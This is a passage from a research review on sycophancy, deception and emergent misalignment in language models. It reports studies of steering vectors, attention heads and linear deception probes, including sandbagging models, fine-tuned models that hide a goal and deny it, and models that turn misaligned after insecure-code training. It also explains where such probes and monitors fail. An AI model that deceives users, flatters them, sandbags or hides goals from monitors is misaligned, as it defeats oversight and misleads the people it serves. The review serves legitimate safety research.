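| Model | Behavior | Same-type vector | Other-type vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual sycophancy | 68 | 64 |
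| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion sycophancy | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual sycophancy | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion sycophancy | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, the vectors are nearly interchangeable. In Llama, each vector works better on its own type but still has a third to a half of the effect on the other, so the dissociation is only partial. The study has no random-vector control, so some of the effect on the other type in Llama may come from general disruption.

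The difference between the models could come from their writing as well as from their internals. As a control, Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on only the words in the replies. In Gemma it reached 0.97 on factual cases and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the activation probes. In Llama it reached 0.88 and 0.84, so the activations added somewhat more. Gemma seems to give in with stock phrases. It tells the user they are "absolutely right to challenge me" in one factual example and says they are right to push back in one opinion example. A probe or steering vector that relied on such phrases would transfer well between the two types. The study tested the word-based classifier only on the type it was trained on. Testing it on the other type would show how much of Gemma's transfer comes from wording.

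Steering against each type of sycophancy separately may work better in Llama. Without spoiling the replies, a single combined vector reduced sycophancy to 11% for factual cases and 14% for opinions at best. Separate vectors at separate strengths reduced it to 9% and 7%. Some of this gain is expected, because varying two strengths gives the researcher many more settings from which to choose the best result.

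### Shared parts, different signals

Directions describe what a model represents at one layer, but not which components produced the signal or where it goes next. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied attention heads, which carry information from one token to another in each layer. They used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. They copied activations from the run without the user's wrong answer into the run with it, and checked which copies restored the right answer.

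In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the final token around layer 12, but the answer only appeared from layer 17. A few early heads carried the opinion, and switching them off removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. The later heads did the same job whether or not the user had expressed an opinion. When the researchers swapped the letters attached to two answers, the late heads that mattered for the swap were largely the ones that mattered for sycophancy (r = 0.85). For the early heads, the correlation was only 0.26. So the early signal is specific to the user's opinion, while the final step is the model's ordinary way of choosing an answer. Steering tests at layers 12 and 20 could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether sycophancy has its own mechanism.

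The early heads were consistent across several ways of stating an opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the user disagreed in a second turn, and when the user described the answer without using any of its words. The last result makes it unlikely that the heads only copy words from the prompt.

But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. Most tests count both cases as sycophantic agreement, yet a monitor built on cases where the user states an opinion might miss a model that changes its answer in response to vague doubt. The study covers three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in two of them the opinion signal was spread over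 more heads, so the clearer result in Llama may not be typical.

Two behaviors can also use the same heads but produce different directions, as Pandey (2026) points out in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changed between conditions. In five models, agreeing with a user on a contested opinion and agreeing with a false statement shared far more heads than chance would produce. But the directions those heads wrote for the two behaviors were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between −0.14 and 0.14. So the low cosine similarity that Baez and colleagues found in Llama might come from common heads that handle facts and opinions differently.

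Any two tasks are likely to share some heads, because a few heads are active in almost every task. In Pandey's controls, unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic shared heads at 4 to 7 times the chance rate, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involved judging correctness. The same heads also take part in lying, which is relevant to whether deception is a single signal.

*Gotta Catch them all* also found mixed evidence. It prompted Gemma-2-9B to be sycophantic out of warmth, approval-seeking or conflict avoidance in 948 situations. A probe told the three modes apart perfectly from layer 14 onward, although a judge model reading the replies identified them only 57.8% of the time. Some separation was guaranteed because the system prompts differed between conditions. A probe still reached 96.7% without persona prompts, but in that test the situations differed between modes. The three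 modes nevertheless shared a dominant direction and mostly used the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads examined, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two modes, and none were specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance.

### Skeptics, judges and a broader cause

A different experiment seems to support a single cause. If sycophancy comes from a general readiness to please, moving a model toward a less deferential character should reduce it, even if that character isn't explicitly about sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge from the library Lu and colleagues built for the Assistant Axis. They compared these with a vector made specifically for sycophancy, computed as a difference in means over about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

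The test used 300 philosophy questions. In each, the user states an opinion, and the model chooses between an answer that matches it and one that doesn't. The main measure was the log-probability of the matching answer minus that of the other. The table also gives the percentage-point change in how often the model chose the matching answer.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: log-probability gap | Gemma: matching answers | Qwen 3 32B: log-probability gap | Qwen: matching answers |
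|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

The vectors for the three roles achieved on average 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen when measured by log-probability, and about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen when measured by the models' actual choices. On both measures, these vectors reduced sycophancy substantially, although they were built without any examples of it. Kelkar and colleagues also cite a study in which the agreeableness of an assigned persona correlated with sycophancy at up to 0.87. Both results fit a broad disposition that underlies many sycophantic replies.

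The case for a common mechanism is weaker because the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17. As Kelkar and colleagues note, this alone doesn't rule one out, but it means the vectors may reduce agreement in different ways.

In Qwen, much of the effect may not be specific to the roles. Random vectors of the same strength produced an average change of −0.76, and the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that. Steering *away* from a Contrarian role reduced the log-probability gap by 2.27, the same amount as steering *toward* Devil's Advocate. A single scale from deferential to critical does not easily explain both results. The evidence for a role-specific effect is better in Gemma, where random vectors did little and the role vectors were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond them.

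If sycophancy came from a general readiness to please, steering toward agreeable roles should also increase it. The unsteered Gemma model chose the matching answer 59.7% of the time, which left room for an increase. Steering it toward Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator changed the log-probability gap by between −0.05 and +0.10. Qwen started at 84%, so a failure to rise there is weaker evidence. Perhaps the critical roles reduce sycophancy by adding a habit of objecting, without changing whatever causes the agreement.

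The experiment also can't settle whether praise and agreement have a common cause, because it measured only agreement, and only on questions of opinion. In a check on facts, Qwen was given eight true and eight false claims, and all 16 answers stayed correct under the Skeptic and Judge vectors. That suggests the model hadn't simply started contradicting everyone, though 16 claims are few and the AI reviewer that graded the replies knew which vector was in use.

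A fairer comparison would be to steer one model with the Skeptic vector and measure praise, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement together, on questions where all three can rise and fall. If praise and sycophantic agreement dropped together while genuine agreement held steady, and random vectors did not have a similar effect, a broader cause would be much more plausible. For now, the evidence that praise and agreement have separate mechanisms is stronger than the evidence that they share one. It is less certain that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate, because one agreement signal and one truth signal could account for most of the published results.

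## Deception: one signal or a family of signals

A single marker could detect every kind of lie if a model has one internal signal for lying. If it has several, a marker that works on the lies researchers have collected may miss kinds they haven't thought of. Sycophantic agreement is a kind of lying if a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and the truth probes of Ying and colleagues almost entirely missed it.

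### A probe built from two instructions

Much of the recent work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2025. Their training data pairs each factual statement with two system prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "dishonest". The researchers write the same statement into the model's reply both times and train a linear probe to tell from the activations which prompt came before it. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the training text includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. Any difference between the two cases must therefore come from the instruction, and the researchers hope this difference is the intention to deceive.

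The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on more realistic deception, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AUROC figures, which depend only on how the probe ranks replies.

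The probe also often flags harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive, according to follow-up work described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). One explanation is that the probe partly separates recalling facts from making things up. The friendly pirate's high score on the invented villain marker was the same kind of false alarm.

### Two thousand probes

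Natarajan and colleagues tested which choice in building a deception probe most affects its performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the statements for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

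The researchers conclude that these probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of a lie. That is plausible, but each factor's share depends on how widely they varied it. They tried only three layers in Gemma but dozens of instruction pairs with very different meanings. A probe can also be sensitive to an instruction without detecting intent.

If the instructions matter so much, different types of deception may need different instructions. Natarajan and colleagues had Claude write pairs of prompts for 16 types, from white lies to forgery. For concealment, one prompt tells the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the other tells it to hide how it knows things or leave out relevant context. They also wrote seven control pairs for harmless behavior, such as joking, and 34 pairs that reworded the general contrast between honest and dishonest.

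The probes were then evaluated on ten test sets, most of them from two benchmarks. MASK uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. Liars' Bench contains lies and honest answers that open models wrote. The table gives AUROC for five of the test sets and the average over all ten. The best matched probe is the probe for a specific type of deception that did best on that test set.

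| Test set | Standard probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, which they chose on a small validation set and used everywhere, averaged 0.721, only slightly better than the standard one.

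On MASK's known facts, the standard probe did worse than guessing, perhaps because, as Natarajan and colleagues suspect, it treats a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. In one case, the system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe built from instructions about overt lies did not.

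The average of 0.797 is inflated because the researchers picked the best probe for each test set after seeing the results. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and a researcher tests them on 27 lies and 27 honest replies, the size of the smallest test set. Each measured value will typically be off by about 0.07, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the 16 will be about 0.83. Selection can only raise the average, but the real inflation is probably smaller than in this example because errors on the same replies are correlated and the other test sets are larger.

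Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the best-matched probes had come first by chance. They picked the best probe on half of a test set, then ranked all 16 on the other half. The same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance, so some of the matches are real. However, picking a probe this way requires labeled examples of the kind of lie it should catch, and a researcher who has those can train a probe on them directly. When Natarajan and colleagues did this, the new probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test sets.

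Matching is therefore most useful when a developer knows what kind of deception to expect but has no examples. To simulate this, Natarajan and colleagues had the model produce honest and deceptive replies for each of the 16 types. The matched probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe for 12. This test is still fairly easy, since the model deceived on instruction, as it did in the probes' training data.

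The 16 types also overlap heavily. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. Six other probes, including those for concealment and overt lies, formed a looser group at 0.53. Backstabbing, hoaxes and pretense formed a third group, and counterfeit evidence did not group with any other type. Natarajan and colleagues argue against a universal detector, but they suggest that the 16 probes pick up a smaller number of core directions for deceptive intent.

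### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

Models told to lie usually do, but sometimes they ignore the instruction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used such cases to find out what a probe detects. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered factual questions under system prompts telling them to be honest or deceptive. A linear probe separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. But the models may have told the truth in 29% to 41% of the replies they gave when told to deceive.

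In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 when the model had lied and 0.998 when it had given the correct answer. If the probe detected lies, it should have done worse on the correct answers. Kumar concludes that it detects the state the deceptive prompt puts the model in, whether or not a lie follows. This state could include an intention to deceive that the model doesn't carry out, but it could also be only a trace of the prompt.

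Probes can also fail when the style of the replies changes. Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each. Probes trained on ordinary replies fell to chance in the largest model. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC recovered to 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the largest. The activations evidently contained a signal that holds across styles, which the narrower training had missed. The probes could still be detecting the instruction to deceive, because every deceptive reply followed one.

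Changing the kind of deception did more lasting harm to the probes' performance. Kumar trained probes on factual lies, on deception in role-play, and on MASK cases in which the model contradicted its own belief, then tested each probe on all three. Each cell gives the AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model, then the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Trained on | Factual lies | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
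| Factual lies | 0.998 / 1.00 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.00 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.147 is as informative as one of 0.853, since reversing the probe's sign would turn one into the other. So the direction for factual lies does pick up something in the MASK cases, but with the sign reversed. The sign isn't stable within one family of models, because the same transfer gave 0.753 in the 12-billion-parameter model. This looks more like an incidental cue that goes with lying in one dataset and honesty in another than a signal for deception. Choosing a different layer didn't help.

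Kumar also concludes that no single direction encodes deception, but the experiment shows only that the useful direction isn't the one along which activations vary most. Probes limited to the direction with the most variation had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, and probes limited to the top five such directions had an AUROC of at least 0.91. A linear probe on the full activations also uses a single direction, and its AUROC was 0.998. Frising and Balcells similarly found that the direction with the most variation wasn't the useful one for personality traits.

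### Told to lie, or tempted to

Deployed models that deceive their users have usually not been told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared deception with and without instructions in Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt described a scenario and contained a fact the user would ask about. In the instructed condition, the prompt also included an instruction to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous condition, it included an incentive to deceive but no such instruction, and a judge model classified the replies as honest or deceptive.

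| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The probe trained on spontaneous deception did no worse on instructed deception, but the reverse transfer was weaker. The 0.918 also comes from the best combination of token positions that Luikham found. Instructed deception may contain the spontaneous signal plus extra cues from the instruction, which would explain the asymmetry. A probe trained on instructed cases could rely on cues that spontaneous cases lack, while one trained on spontaneous cases would have to use the signal common to both. Luikham suggests instead that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, which make for a more general probe, or that its noisier labels made the probe less likely to rely on quirks of the training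 data.

The finer distinction between fabrication, omission and honesty did not transfer from instructed to spontaneous cases. A probe trained on instructed cases recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but classified 99.5% of honest replies correctly. It apparently classified most of the spontaneous deception as honest.

In steering, however, the instructed direction was much stronger than the spontaneous one for fabrication and weaker for omission. On spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed direction to the model raised the judge's fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. On the same prompts, the instructed direction raised the omission score from 50 to 76, and the spontaneous one raised it to 88. So Luikham's general finding that instructed directions steer better depends largely on the fabrication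 results.

Subtracting the directions also made the model more honest in scenarios where it had fabricated something without being told to. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one did so for 86%. Subtracting random directions did so for 35%, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the model, and there were few such scenarios.

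Luikham got the strongest steering directions from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but deception was easier to detect elsewhere. At that token, a probe for spontaneous deception reached only 0.604. This may be because the model is processing the same incentive whether or not it ends up deceiving, and its choice only becomes detectable as it writes.

The instructed and spontaneous directions were also nearly perpendicular at the last prompt token, with cosine similarities of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Over the tokens of the reply, the similarities were 0.52 and 0.44. Luikham measured these at layer 35, just after the layers used for steering. Two almost unrelated directions seem able to start a model deceiving and lead to replies with much in common. A monitor that reads the reply could then use one signal for both kinds of deception, but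 a developer trying to prevent deception would have to address each separately.

### Truth directions, from general to specific

A lie depends on what the model takes to be true, so a general lie detector might rely on a general representation of truth. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of statement, which were definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

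Besides sycophantic lies, the clear exception was a set in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the request and counts as the lie. A probe trained on this set scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is unsurprising if it mostly learned literal truth, because the set's labels reverse literal truth. Here, as in the Boeing case, part of the disagreement is about what should count as deception.

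Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions separately. They trained a probe on all the kinds of statement and lie together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate on every kind. After removing the general directions, they trained a new probe on each kind alone. These probes were highly accurate on their own kind and close to chance on the rest, so the model also represents truth in ways specific to one kind of statement.

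A direction that works on everything might only be a sum of separate signals, as in the earlier (1, 1) example, but an erasure experiment makes that less likely. Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to recognize one of the five kinds, then trained probes on the remaining kinds. Each probe still worked perfectly on its own kind but now failed on some of the others. If each kind had only its own signal, erasing one should not have disrupted transfer between two others. Their analysis suggests that three to six kinds share much of the information, and that less is common to all kinds or specific to one.

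How much the signal for sycophantic lies differs from the signal for other lies depends partly on training. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, before it was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. The number of deception signals in a model may therefore not be fixed, since further training can make the signals for two kinds of lie less alike.

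### Personas as a shortcut

Probes pick up quirks of their training data, so one idea is to build the marker from something other than examples of lies. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) starts from the view that a model infers what kind of character is speaking and writes accordingly. If so, many kinds of deception may come from a few kinds of character.

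In one study, researchers had small Llama models play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. In each role, the models answered questions such as what to include in a project handoff when earlier warnings reflect badly on the writer. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and found the three directions along which the roles varied most. They trained probes using only each reply's position along those three directions.

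These probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most pairs of datasets, although some did worse on the data they were trained on. This makes sense, because a probe with three inputs is much less able to learn the quirks of one dataset than a probe with thousands. Sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them, while deception datasets showed no clear pattern.

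Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried the approach on larger models and on Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. Probes trained on instruction pairs do poorly on most of the benchmark at a strict threshold. In the hardest set, which contains questions about hazardous topics, the model sometimes denies knowing an answer it knows. On this set, the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, and Mahadik and Skapars' persona direction, rebuilt for this model, had 0.15 at the same layer.

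Nearly all the lies in that set are claims of ignorance, while the deceptive roles spin facts and withhold information. Al Zami and colleagues therefore added ten roles, including four characters who know the answer and pretend not to. At the model's middle layer, this raised the direction's average AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 in a test of transfer between datasets. Ordinary probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.73 on the others. The new direction also beat ordinary probes in two of the three other models but failed in Qwen2.5-72B, where it scored 0.45 and the probes scored 0.56.

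Much of the gain came from the wording of the replies. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.92 on the hazardous questions, because most of the honest replies don't. To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues looked only at replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. The persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on them, but 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733. Activations vary along relatively few directions, so even a random one can line up with some difference between the two groups of questions.

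Al Zami and colleagues then built a different marker, for whether the model knows the answer. They wrote 60 easy questions and 60 that nobody could answer, followed each with the same denial, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This knowledge direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, both above the random range. It scored just above that range in Qwen and within it in Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test on. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the topics of those questions may explain some of the result.

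These results suggest that a marker could track at least two things in a lie about knowledge, a deceptive manner and knowledge that contradicts the words. The persona direction mostly tracks manner, and what it tracks may not be specific to deception. When the hazardous questions were left out, a direction that contrasted sycophantic roles with blunt ones transferred slightly better than the deception direction (0.94 against 0.92), although none of its roles was a liar. Directions from random groupings of characters did clearly worse than the deception direction, so the contrast between characters has to be relevant.

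### Two explanations and how to tell them apart

One explanation for all this is that every kind of lie shares a signal with the others and also has signals of its own. The other is that they share no signal, and a detector that looks broad is several unrelated detectors added together. Training a detector on every kind of lie at once cannot distinguish these explanations, but testing it on a kind left out of training can.

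In a toy model, any lie raises a shared number by 1, and each kind of lie also raises its own separate number by 3. Every number has random noise with standard deviation 1. If a marker separates lies from honest replies by d standard deviations, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference-in-means marker built from one kind of lie weights the shared number by 1 and that kind's own number by 3. It separates that kind from honest replies by 3.16 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.99. For any other kind, only the shared number contributes to the separation, which falls to 1/3.16 = 0.32 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.59.

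If the marker is instead built from ten kinds of deception in equal parts, the shared difference is still 1, but each private difference shrinks to 0.3, and the AUROC on an eleventh kind rises to 0.70. As more kinds are added, it approaches 0.76. If there is no shared signal, the AUROC on an unseen kind stays at 0.5 however many kinds are in the training data.

Al Zami and colleagues' results on Llama mostly fit the shared-signal pattern. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.98 on that dataset and 0.73 on the others. Probes trained on every dataset except the one being tested averaged 0.85, or 0.92 without the hazardous questions. Kumar's reversed scores don't fit the toy model, in which transfer scores never fall below 0.5. Explaining them requires a cue that rises with one kind of lie and falls with another, and such cues could hide a weak shared signal.

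Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Telling FIBS*, training probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood. In nearly all of them, the conversation itself or common knowledge shows that the statement is false. They then tested the probes on lies that the text doesn't reveal. One test used open models developed in China, which sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive topics. There, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest.

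Another test used eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. A model without the goal could honestly give the same denial, so the wording alone doesn't show whether a reply is a lie. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, about 0.82 for two, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. Cooney and colleagues had tested an instruction-pair probe on models trained the same way. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on these models, where 0.50 is chance.

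Hollinsworth and colleagues' result is good evidence for a shared signal, but the signal may be narrower than deception. About three quarters of their training transcripts add a follow-up question about the model's previous answer, such as whether it was accurate, and the hidden-goal test also asks the model whether it responded truthfully. The probes may therefore detect a model falsely vouching for its previous answer. Cooney and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They also trained a probe on the model's answer when asked whether it had just lied, and that probe kept more of its accuracy on the fine-tuned models, falling from 0.81 to 0.65. Some of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are small neural networks that combine several layers, so their success doesn't imply a single direction.

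Wrong labels can make a shared signal look absent. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. One model had supposedly learned that its user was female and should deny knowing it, yet in new situations it still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. A probe that finds no lie in such a model may be right. Hollinsworth and colleagues make a similar argument about the model that underperforms in mathematics. AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when an example of the hidden behavior appeared in the conversation, which suggests the model hadn't represented its own behavior until then.

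A weak shared signal with stronger local ones fits the evidence better than unrelated detectors do, but a weak signal is of limited use as an alarm. In the toy model, even the ideal shared marker catches only 9% of an unseen kind of lie if it can flag at most 1% of honest replies. With the same 1% limit, each of Al Zami and colleagues' six detectors caught fewer than half of the lies in every model tested.

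*AgentDecept (2026)* trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation by software agents. Its falsification probe also ranked runs well, with an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 18.9% of the falsified runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The activations came from a second model that read transcripts written by Gemini, so the probe was detecting signs of deception in the text and could not have detected Gemini's intentions.

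A better test would use only lies the model was not told to tell, check the model's beliefs separately, and use the same wording for lies and honest replies. Researchers could then add types of lies to the training set one at a time and see whether AUROC on the types left out keeps rising above what random directions achieve.

Even this design assumes that one model has one set of beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with users on a free plan. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When free users asked about the same goal, the model also denied it, but the probe caught only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users may not believe it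 has the goal. If so, the probe correctly found no lie, but a developer who tested only the free version would have missed the goal.

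## Evil personas and misalignment from narrow training

The Bird Labs model misbehaved only towards the customers it had learned to steer. But narrow training can also make a model misbehave on topics far from its training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests whose answers contained security flaws. On questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick cash or argued for enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. It mostly disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

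Emergent misalignment is a strong test case because the change spreads the way a trait would. In many of the studies so far, a prompt told the model to show the trait, and the prompt itself could affect the activations. In studies of emergent misalignment, researchers instead change the model's weights by training it on one topic, then ask ordinary questions about others. If a single internal trait underlies many kinds of bad behavior, strengthening it with coding examples should also affect answers about money, politics and health, and this is roughly what happens. But the same pattern could arise without a single trait. Training might weaken several separate restraints at once, or bad behavior might spread to prompts that resemble the training data.

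In the usual measurement, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Even a badly affected model therefore answers most questions normally, and rates from different studies are hard to compare.

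### Similar directions and a toxic character

The best-known evidence for a single mechanism comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They averaged a misaligned model's activations separately over misaligned and aligned replies, then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. Adding the resulting direction to the ordinary model's activations made it misaligned. Removing the part of each activation that lies along this direction made many different misaligned models more aligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that directions from models with different training data had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

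The ablation result matters more because it shows that one model's direction affects another model's behavior. However, Soligo and colleagues also found directions for specific kinds of misalignment, so there could be several mechanisms beneath the general one. This resembles the mix of general and specific truth directions that Ying and colleagues found.

OpenAI researchers got a similar result without choosing the contrast themselves. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose. They steered the ordinary model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment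 while leaving at most 10% of replies incoherent. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, whether the training data was insecure code or bad advice on subjects such as health, law or car maintenance.

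Their explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters, some of them nasty. Strengthening a nasty character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so training strengthens that character, including its other habits. This is close to Allport's functional equivalence, in that insecure code and a suggestion to rob a bank are two expressions of one tendency. It also explains why the effect occurs only when the intent seems bad, since a security teacher who writes vulnerable examples isn't a nasty character.

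Two other experiments by Wang and colleagues support this account. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for wrong answers, and these models also became broadly misaligned. A model fine-tuned on written answers might copy a villain's style from the text, but a reward contains almost no information about style, so the reasoning models probably already had the character. Some of them mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought. In the second, 35 training steps on correct health advice reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.5%. Training in one domain could therefore largely undo misalignment caused by training in another, although this model still wrote more insecure code than one retrained on correct code.

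Still, the toxic persona is one of ten features that Wang and colleagues found. Several respond to sarcasm, satire or fiction, and the features' directions are more similar than chance would predict but far from identical. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase errors. Misbehavior also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave users more harmful recommendations. The toxic persona may be the strongest of several related features.

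### Several features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with at most 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice. In all four models, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant.

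A rise in a feature's activity was a poor predictor of its effect on behavior. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 plausible features per model from those that had shifted most, and only 20% of them caused misalignment under steering. Among the features they tested, larger shifts were not associated with stronger steering effects. A monitor that tracks the features that rose most could easily be tracking ones that don't cause misalignment.

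Steering the ordinary Gemma 3 27B with one successful feature, which activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, made 62% of its replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In the other three models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same pool. Each feature's highest misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less for the random features and 2% to 5% for the hand-picked ones, so general disruption from steering can't explain the result.

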